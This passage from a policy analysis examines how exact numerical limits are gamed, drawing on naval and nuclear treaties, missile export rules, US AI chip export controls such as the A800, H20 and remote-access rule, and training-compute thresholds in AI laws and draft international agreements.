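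A small average distortion can still do considerable harm. Heavier cars are more dangerous to pedestrians and to people in other cars, and Ito and Sallee estimate the resulting loss at roughly $1 billion a year. For an AI limit, the share of developers who game it matters less than what the most dangerous of them can build.

The size of a bunch is also a poor measure of harm further below the limit. A company buying a rival for $20 million had no need to adjust the price after 2001, because the deal was already far below the threshold. Most of the additional mergers that Wollmann found could therefore have happened without creating a bunch. Similarly, if a new method let a developer build a dangerous model with a tenth of the permitted compute, an enforcer that looked for gaming only among runs close to 10^24 FLOP would miss it.

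### Bans, and limits with few subjects

All of these limits can be exceeded legally. A French firm may employ 51 people if it sets up a works council, and a large merger may go ahead if the authorities do not object. Researchers can therefore observe who is above the limit and estimate how many others stayed below it to avoid the extra requirements. If an enforcer successfully banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, researchers would have no runs above the limit to observe. They would have to use records from before the ban to guess how many developers would have crossed the limit and how far they would have gone. Those records would soon be out of date because the scale of training changes quickly.

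The method also needs many subjects. Ito and Sallee had between about 1,100 and 1,700 car models a year and still could not measure the bunch at one step for Japan's smallest class of car, because few of those cars were that heavy. They estimated 2.3 times as many models as expected, with a standard error of 2.3, which is too imprecise to show that there was any bunch. A handful of AI laboratories would be too few to produce a smooth curve. A laboratory that stopped at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP might be gaming the limit or might have run out of money.

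Crowding just below a limit is harder to interpret when the limit is a round number, because engineers may choose round numbers when they plan a training run, just as companies do when they agree on a price. An enforcer with only a few laboratories to watch could learn more from their internal plans than from these statistics. If a laboratory cut a planned project from 3 × 10^24 FLOP to 9.9 × 10^23 soon after the ban but kept the same goals, the project would deserve a closer look.

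Bunching cannot show whether the same companies would have behaved better under a vague law. If France had imposed its duties on "large" firms without defining the word, some owners might have stopped hiring at 30 employees and others at 80, depending on how they expected a court to read it. They might have avoided the duties just as often, but researchers would have no single size at which to look for avoidance. A fair comparison would need similar companies, inspected equally well, under an exact limit and a vague one. The American merger reform does not provide one, because it changed how much the authorities knew, while the same vague standard applied before and after 2001.

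## Case histories: arms treaties and AI chip controls

When a limit binds only a few governments or companies, statistics are of little use, and the best evidence is the record of what each one built or tested. Three arms limits and the US controls on AI chips relied on published numbers, and in each case someone built or tested right up to the number.

### The 10,000-ton cruiser

The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922, hoping to "reduce the burdens of competition in armament", as its preamble put it (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The treaty limited how many battleships and aircraft carriers each navy could have. Cruisers, which were smaller and faster, could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that navies could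 build as many cruisers as they liked.

Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, explains that tonnage is complicated, so the signatories needed a common way to measure it. They agreed on a ton of 2,240 pounds and a "standard" displacement that included crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel. Designers could therefore add fuel without it counting toward the limit. Japan's Myōkō class displaced nearly 15,000 tons fully loaded.

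The ceiling quickly became the normal size for a large cruiser. American designers were so careful about weight that the *Pensacola*, their first cruiser built under the treaty, came out about 900 tons below the ceiling. Italy's four Zara-class ships exceeded it, displacing between 11,326 and 11,712 tons, as did Japan's eight large cruisers of the Myōkō and Takao classes, which averaged about 11,500.

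The treaty provided no inspectors and no court. Britain got good evidence about the Italian ships only by accident, when the damaged *Gorizia* had to use a dry dock at Gibraltar in 1936. A government that suspected cheating could complain, call for a conference or build more ships of its own.

Closing the gap in the rule took eight years. According to Naval Gazing (2019), the United States proposed at Geneva in 1927 to limit each large navy's cruisers to around 250,000 tons in total, enough for 25 ships of the maximum size. Britain wanted 70 smaller ones to protect its trade, and the talks failed. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty limited total cruiser tonnage for Britain, the United States and Japan. Japan's share for cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches was 108,400 tons. Its eight large cruisers used 80,000 tons of this on paper but really displaced about 92,000, a hidden excess larger than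 a whole cruiser.

Japan designed its Mogami-class cruisers right up to the new gun limit of 6.1 inches. Each ship carried fifteen guns of exactly that size and had a declared displacement of 8,500 tons, though the real figure was about 11,000. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and both treaties' cruiser limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The ships were easy to convert, and from 1939 Japan replaced the guns on each with ten 8-inch ones.

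Even so, the 10,000-ton limit had a large effect on the size of ships. The heaviest ships built under it exceeded it by about 17 per cent, whereas the United States built heavy cruisers of around 14,500 tons once it had ended. The limit did not prevent an expensive competition in cruisers in the 1920s, because it applied to each ship and countries were competing on the size of their fleets.

### Measuring a 150-kiloton explosion

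The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It was to ban underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT, from 31 March 1976. Both governments said they would respect the limit before ratifying the treaty.

Neither could measure the other's explosions directly. Seismologists estimated the yield from the magnitude of the tremor, and the relation between the two depends on the local rock. One published formula for the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is

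m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y,

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. A comparable formula for the American site in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the signal, is

m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y.

A legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would produce a tremor of about magnitude 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to it would estimate the yield at about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts corrected for the difference in rock between the two sites, but they disagreed about how large the correction should be.

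In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet nuclear tests had likely violated the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Many seismologists thought the government overestimated Soviet yields because its correction for geological differences between the test sites was too small. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. The treaty required the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests, which would have narrowed the disagreement, but only once it was ratified. The United States delayed ratification partly because it doubted that it could verify the limit.

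The two governments solved this circular problem in August and September 1988, when each measured one explosion at the other's test site. A 1990 protocol gave each side the right to put instruments on the other's site for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, more than sixteen years after it was signed.

The negotiators had foreseen honest mistakes, since designers cannot predict a yield exactly. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. This was sensible, but it also gave a ready excuse to a government that wanted to exceed the limit in small steps, for example by testing at 165 kilotons. The 1974 treaty also exempted explosions for digging canals or releasing gas, so under that treaty alone either side could have tested a larger weapon and claimed it was for engineering. To prevent this, a companion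 treaty in 1976 applied the same 150-kiloton limit to these explosions and capped the combined yield of a group fired together at 1,500 kilotons.

The limit restricted test explosions more than it restricted weapons. American laboratories still developed the W88 warhead, with a reported yield of about 475 kilotons, by testing at lower yields and calculating how it would perform at full yield. An AI developer could similarly use small legal training runs to predict how a large illegal one would behave, but it would still have to carry out the large run to have the model.

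### Missiles with a range of 280 kilometres

The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded by seven governments in 1987, is an arrangement among exporting countries rather than a treaty. Its members agreed to a strong presumption against exporting any missile that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The weight was roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance was about what a country would need to strike its neighbours' main targets. Each government decides on its own exports.

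Exporters offered missiles just below the Missile Technology Control Regime's threshold of a 300 km range and a 500 kg payload. Russia's Iskander-E has an advertised range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, while the version Russia keeps for itself can fly about 500 km. Russia and India advertised their jointly developed BrahMos cruise missile with a range of 290 km. After India joined the regime in 2016, the partners extended the range to well over 400 km, so the earlier limit had not been a technical one.

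A longer argument concerned China's M-11 missile, whose reported range was 280 km with an 800 kg payload. That range was below the limit, but a missile flies farther with a lighter load, and American officials concluded that an M-11 carrying 500 kg would exceed 300 km. The United States imposed sanctions over transfers to Pakistan in 1991 and again in 1993. It lifted the second set in 1994, when China agreed that the test should be whether a missile was *inherently* capable of carrying 500 kg for 300 km, whatever load the seller intended.

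That settled what the limit meant without changing either number. Compute limits raise the same question, because a developer can use less compute to train a model and more to run it afterward.

Buyers of missiles just under the limit still got formidable weapons, but not the longer-range ones. A government 400 km from an Iskander-E is safer than it would be at the same distance from the Russian version. How much safer depends on how hard it would be for the buyer to extend the range, and the BrahMos case suggests that a manufacturer, at least, can do so fairly easily.

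### The first chip limits and the A800

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it both scored 4,800 or more for computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of exchange, or *interconnect bandwidth*, matters because large training runs divide the work among thousands of chips, which constantly share results.

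Nvidia's leading chip on the market, the A100, scored 4,992 and had an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. A month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but an interconnect speed of 400. In March 2023 it added the H800, a version of the newer and much faster H100 that kept nearly all of its speed for AI work but cut the interconnect speed from 900 to 400.

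The A800 and H800 were legal because a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering whichever figure mattered less to its customers. Both chips connected to other chips more slowly than the A100, but the A800 matched its computing speed and the H800 was much faster. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that four large Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including around 100,000 A800s for delivery that year.

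The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. To work around the chips' slower links, its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication and restricted how widely the model could send data between servers. The limit therefore required extra effort and reduced performance somewhat, but it did not prevent DeepSeek from training a model close to the state of the art.

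### Total processing performance

BIS replied on 17 October 2023, a year after the first rule, with the amendments in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the interconnect condition, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. It also formally defined *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number).

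The formula includes a factor of 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The H100 performs about 989 trillion such steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989 × 8, or 15,824. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Because the formula multiplies by the number of bits, a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's TPP by quoting the chip's speed in a different format.

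A limit on TPP alone would have been easy to avoid by making smaller chips. If the H100's design were cut into four identical quarters, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 limit, and a customer could buy four. BIS therefore added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H100 covers 814 square millimetres and has a density of 19.4, and each quarter would have the same density. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip faced the strictest controls if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.

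A second tier covered somewhat weaker data-centre chips, those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The conditions were now mostly alternatives, any one of which could bring a chip under the controls, so a designer had to avoid several at once. The quickest way to lower density was to spread a small amount of performance over a large, expensive piece of silicon.

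Gaming chips not meant for data centres were controlled only if their total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, at 5,285, exceeded that limit. By the end of December 2023, Nvidia had announced a version for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,707.

### A warning and the H20

On 2 December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo addressed chip designers at a defence conference in California. If a company redesigned a chip around a particular "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

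This was an attempt to add a vague threat to an exact limit. Nvidia could still see from the published number what was currently legal, but a product designed to fit just below it might become illegal as soon as it appeared. Because chips are expensive to develop and stock, Nvidia would have had good reason to stay well below the limit if it had believed the warning.

Nvidia began taking orders for such a product, the H20, within about two months. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. Its arithmetic was only 15 per cent as fast as the H100's. But the rule did not limit memory, and it no longer limited interconnect speed. The H20 had the full interconnect speed of 900 gigabytes per second, and it could read its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100.

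Fast memory is particularly useful for running a finished model. A model writes its answer in small pieces, and the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory for each one. The chip often finishes its arithmetic before the next values arrive. A chip with a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed can therefore be about as good at this work, though it is far worse for training. Chips like this, which the limit had allowed, became more valuable when companies began to get better answers by letting models reason for longer.

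Analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s in China in 2024. Measured by TPP, a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s.

The government acted sixteen months after Raimondo's warning, under a different president. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. Ignoring a threat to tighten the limits can evidently be expensive, but in this case the loss came too late to change the chip's design.

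### Licences given back

The stricter limit lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government had promised to grant licences for the H20, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. China's authorities meanwhile discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. A January 2026 rule then moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Buyers also have to screen their own customers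 to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The effect could be much larger than anything Nvidia achieved by redesigning chips. If Nvidia sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could apply to sell 500,000 to China. Those 500,000 chips would have more than three times the combined TPP of a million H20s.

The table shows what each limit left open. The last column gives the time between the date of the rule and the date the government closed the gap.

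| Rule | What remained available | Figures | TPP compared with an H100 | Time to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800 | Score 4,992; interconnect 400 GB/s | 32% | 12 months |
| October 2022 | H800 | Score about 15,800; interconnect 400 GB/s | About 100% | 12 months |
| October 2023 | H20 | TPP 2,368; density 2.9 | 15% | 18 months, then reopened |
| October 2022 | Restricted chips rented abroad | No limit | 100% or more | 49 months |

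American chip policy was unpredictable even though exact numbers determined which chips needed a licence, because officials were still free to decide who would get one. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the government stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again for a share of the revenue, and opened the way for a chip with almost seven times the H20's TPP.

### Renting instead of buying

The longest-lasting gap was remote access, which didn't depend on a chip's design. A Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could rent thousands of them in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, under a January 2009 advisory opinion which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export.

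A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (Official American documents now use "super intelligence" for AI in general.) Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

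Each H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so a data centre can supply such customers with up to 758 of them without a licence under the 12,000,000 limit. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the maximum is roughly 333 chips. The limit does not need revising each time a faster chip comes out, because fewer of the faster chips fit within it.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by current standards, since leading American companies have trained models on more than 100,000 chips at once. It could still do serious work, but slowly. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which this cluster could supply in roughly five months. The threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, whereas a limit on training compute applies to the total used.

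### Counting linked data centres together

Without a rule that adds up the computing power a customer rents across sites, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of four data centres. Each site would supply 11.1 million TPP, just under the limit, and the company would have 2,800 chips in total.

The rule addresses this by also applying the limit to *linked data centres*. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If the four sites meet that description, the limit applies to their combined 44.3 million TPP, which is almost four times the limit, so they need a licence.

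The definition is well chosen because a developer who wants to train one large model across four sites has to connect them so that they behave like a single computer, and that connection subjects them to the limit. Unconnected sites stay legal but are less useful, though they could still run four separate experiments, train four smaller models or answer users' questions. A developer could also try to copy a partly trained model from one site to the next by hand, and an inspector would then have to decide whether the sites were working "as a unified whole".

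The exact limit therefore depends on a vaguer phrase, and it is also unclear what counts towards it. If a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two Chinese companies, it exceeds the limit only if their chips are counted together. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on both the threshold and the method of aggregation within the 60 days allowed, and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating their Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's.

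The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried adding up TPP on a larger scale before. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, countries in much of the world would each have had an allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, over three years. Under BIS guidance, chips approved under a licence would count against the host country's allowance, while some authorised companies would have their own allowances. The government never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally abolished it.

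Several other provisions close gaps like those in the older treaties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts systems that recommend products or posts, much as the 1974 test ban exempted peaceful explosions. But a data centre's owner or operator will need a licence if the centre later begins to supply Chinese companies with significant computing power for other work. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get one. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. According to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), companies with American headquarters are exempt if suppliers file monthly reports.

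Much of the rule is less exact than the 12,000,000 figure. BIS will decide licence applications case by case. It also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, but its summary of the rule gives no test for tolerance. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier remote-access arrangements were legal. A company that followed the published position in the 2009 and 2014 opinions may therefore still face a dispute about what it did.

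It is too early to measure the results. According to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The firm also thinks Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them abroad, which would partly reverse the pattern the rule was written to address.

### Did the chip limits fail?

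The October 2022 limit on chip exports came close to failing. For a year, Chinese companies could buy chips with as much computing speed as anyone's, as long as the connections between chips were slower. The faults were the choice of what to measure and the decision to restrict only chips that exceeded both thresholds, so the case doesn't show that every exact limit would have done as badly.

The October 2023 limit had a much greater effect. Nvidia again sold a chip just below the limit, the H20, but it had 85 per cent less TPP than the H100. A Chinese developer needed almost seven H20s, with extra servers and electricity, to do the arithmetic of one H100. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Liang had an incentive to complain, but his remark fits the engineering effort DeepSeek put into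 saving compute.

Gaming also explains only part of what Chinese developers obtained. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which is typical for an H100 with its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million H100s. The true number depends on the mix of chips, and the estimate comes from one firm. If it is roughly right, chips over the limit contributed more computing power than the H20s sold under it in 2024. A vaguer limit would do nothing about smuggling, since smugglers already know they are breaking the law.

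A vague ban on "chips useful for advanced AI" would have covered the redesigned A800, H800 and H20 from the start. It would also have covered many ordinary graphics chips, and the Commerce Department would have had to decide which ones it meant. The licensing decisions of 2025, in which revenue and trade relations counted alongside security, give some idea of how the department might have used that freedom. On this record, a better proxy and quicker revision would have helped more than vaguer wording.

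### From export licences to a global prohibition

The United States uses chip controls to stay ahead of a rival, so a one-year delay serves its purpose. A global enforcer trying to prevent an irreversible disaster would gain much less from a delay unless someone used the time to make the technology safe. A revised limit also stops only further sales, so the A800s and H800s that reached China in 2022 and 2023 stayed there after the law changed.

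Nvidia gamed the limits openly. It had to publish specifications to sell its chips, so Commerce Department officials could compare a new product with the rule on the day it appeared. A laboratory that trained a forbidden model in pieces would have no customers to inform and good reason to hide what it was doing, so the enforcer would need inspectors to discover it.

The United States also restricts other countries' companies while letting its own buy as many chips as they can afford. This makes the controls easier to adopt at home, but the other countries' governments have never agreed to them and have no duty to help enforce them. A global prohibition would set the same limit for every country, and a member that helped another evade it would be breaking its own promise.

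The speed of revision may be the most important difference. BIS can issue a rule on its own authority and put it into force the same week, yet it took 12 months to answer the A800 and about four years to deal with chip rental. The naval powers, which had to agree with one another, took eight years to limit total cruiser tonnage, and the superpowers took sixteen to bring a workable limit on nuclear tests into force. An enforcer whose members had to renegotiate every limit would probably revise its rules at closer to the naval powers' pace than BIS's, even though AI developers can get around a compute limit much faster than a shipyard can build a cruiser.

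## Training limits in AI laws and draft global agreements

Some AI laws already contain a training compute limit, but a developer can legally exceed it. Exceeding the European Union's or California's limit brings extra duties, while the draft global agreements would forbid training beyond theirs. A developer therefore has much more to gain from staying just below the limit in a ban, because doing so would save the whole project rather than only avoid some paperwork and safety testing.

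### Limits that trigger duties

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The count includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks it poses to society at large and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the limit or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.

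A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be subject to these duties. The Commission can designate such a model if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent, based on factors such as test results, training data quality and the number of users. A developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would escape the presumption, so the Commission would have to make the case for designation. Because designation remains possible, developers have less reason to shrink a model to avoid the duties.

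This discretion is tolerable partly because a mistake does limited harm. A wrongly designated developer has to do extra safety work but can ask for a reassessment after six months. If the same power came with a ban, a mistake could end a lawful project.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its limit at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Of the developers whose models exceed it, only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller companies with equally large models have lighter duties.

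These limits depend on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check the compute figures developers report, or to confirm that they have disclosed every relevant training run.

### An unpublished American test

The federal government once had a compute limit too. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which relies on a test of cyber capabilities instead of compute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to voluntarily let the government examine "covered frontier models" for 30 days before releasing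 them to trusted partners. It does not define that term, and instead tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities.

*New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. The developer can therefore get an answer before release, but cannot determine it independently. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies were to see the details. More than two months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

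Some of those companies may have helped to write the test. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear* relays a TechTimes report from July 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI were helping to design the criteria. The evidence is weak because it is second-hand and the account wrongly describes the review as mandatory. Nobody outside the process can check the claim against the framework.

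If the report is right, secrecy stops small developers from aiming just below the benchmark, but it does not stop the companies most able to build dangerous models, because they would know the limit. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) also fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests that officials could keep the detailed tests classified but publish and update a compute or capability limit, so that developers would know whether they faced a review. A global enforcer would probably need a similar arrangement, because few governments would accept a limit that only their rivals' companies could read.

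### Where the draft agreements would draw the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or governing AI internationally. Four of them set numerical limits: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Some also limit the speed of a computing cluster, which the table converts to an approximate number of H100s.

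| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on clusters above | Licence or monitoring of clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

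The highest compute threshold for a training ban is a thousand times the lowest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would have been illegal under the lowest threshold but could have used 200 times as much compute under the highest.

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, as MIRI, the institute that proposed the lowest limit, acknowledges in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. *Scaling laws* predict how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as its training compute grows, but a given error rate does not show whether the model could, for instance, carry out AI research by itself. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the limit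 should be well below the compute used to train the largest current models, even though it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense.

However, a low limit is harder to enforce. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about a million dollars and needs far less equipment than one of 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, because it needs about 10 megawatts of power and has conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container.

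At the speed MIRI assumes, 10,000 H100s would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. An enforcer with that limit could concentrate on very large sites. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it would also have to worry about the container, which could reach the limit in about four months. The lower limit protects better against an unexpected advance in algorithms, but only if inspectors can find small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for small sites would fail before the tracking of new chips does, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Even at the higher limit, they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

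### How exact is the strictest draft?

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the lowest limit and the most detailed text. Its numbers mostly determine when officials become involved, and the officials then have considerable discretion.

| Provision | Exact part | What officials would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of models that predate the agreement | Which activities are safe enough to exempt |
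| Advance approval | 10^22 FLOP | Whether to approve a run, and which techniques to allow |
| Pause orders | None | Whether a model's abilities or behaviour are "worrisome" |
| Monitored clusters | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory | Whether separate chips are working together |
| Restricted research | None | Whether a new method would improve AI "significantly" |
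| Emergency changes | 30 days | Whether waiting would pose "a security risk" |

The general duty not to "materially advance" toward superintelligence applies only "as described in this Agreement". The definition of superintelligence does not help an inspector, because it covers any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test for that ability.

A presumption solves this problem by linking the vague duty to the numerical limit. A developer that breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed under the agreement to be trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors have to prove only how much compute it used. A company that trained a weather model with 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP could not defend itself by showing that the model was harmless. It would have needed an exemption before training. The EU's presumption is gentler because a developer can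 contest it after crossing the limit.

The draft requires approval for training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer has to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute it will use. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the site and approve the run in writing, so a laboratory in either country would need the consent of an official from the other. The inspectors have to check that the run uses only techniques on an approved list. Either inspector may still refuse a run that meets this requirement, or demand changes to it, and the draft sets no test for such a refusal.

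The laboratory in the earlier example wants to use a new training method in a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The run is below the banned level, but the method is not on the list, so the inspectors could not approve it. The laboratory at least gets an answer before it acts, though an overcautious or hostile inspector could block a useful project.

If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can pause an approved training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The standard is vague and the pause has no time limit, but this is the only provision that could stop a model whose abilities turned out to be greater than expected from its compute.

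**Small clusters and small experiments.** Developers may train models with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. They may also keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored data centres, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed in an 8-bit number format, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, they would reach the approval limit of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24. A developer might try to divide a large training run among several small clusters, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together.

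The restrictions on research apply even to tiny experiments. They cover general training methods that would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to build one. There is no obvious numerical limit to set, because the danger comes from the idea rather than the size of the experiment. A researcher may not know until the experiment is over whether a method will save 5 per cent of the compute or 90 per cent.

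To reduce this uncertainty, the draft would set up a research division to sort restricted work into prohibited and merely monitored categories and to answer questions from individual researchers. Its answers would give a cautious researcher something close to an advance ruling. The division could also modify the definitions, but either the United States or China could veto a change.

The thirty-day emergency power applies to the compute limits, the size of a monitored cluster, and the boundaries of restricted research. It has no exception for training already under way, so a company halfway through a lawful two-month run might find that the run exceeds a newly lowered limit.

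Enforcers would have the most discretion over the most severe measures. Any member state could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes, on "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Because of the presumption, an unauthorised training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would count as such an attempt. The state would normally have to try sanctions or other measures first. It would judge for itself whether its action was necessary and proportionate, and the Executive Council would review that judgment afterwards.

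An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Scher and colleagues kept these deadlines short in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before attacking. They also argue that openly describing the possible use of force makes deterrence clearer and abuse easier to limit. The draft's trigger is clearer than a promise to act against any project that seems threatening, but the draft does not specify whether exceeding the limit by 5 per cent would lead to an inspection, sanctions or an airstrike.

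### Do numbers prevent disputes?

Scher and colleagues justify numerical limits partly by citing earlier treaties that used them, "preempting disputes that would otherwise hinge on differing interpretations" of words. Their leading example is the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, which prevented arguments about what counted as a large explosion but did not prevent the long dispute over the yields of Soviet tests.

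Training limits could lead to similar disputes over measurement. MIRI accepts that counting FLOP still involves technical ambiguities. The draft reduces them by specifying that inspectors count total operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Disagreements about measurement are easier to settle than disagreements about words. Inspectors could rerun part of a training job, much as the superpowers measured explosions at each other's test sites, but they could not measure whether a model's behaviour was "worrisome".

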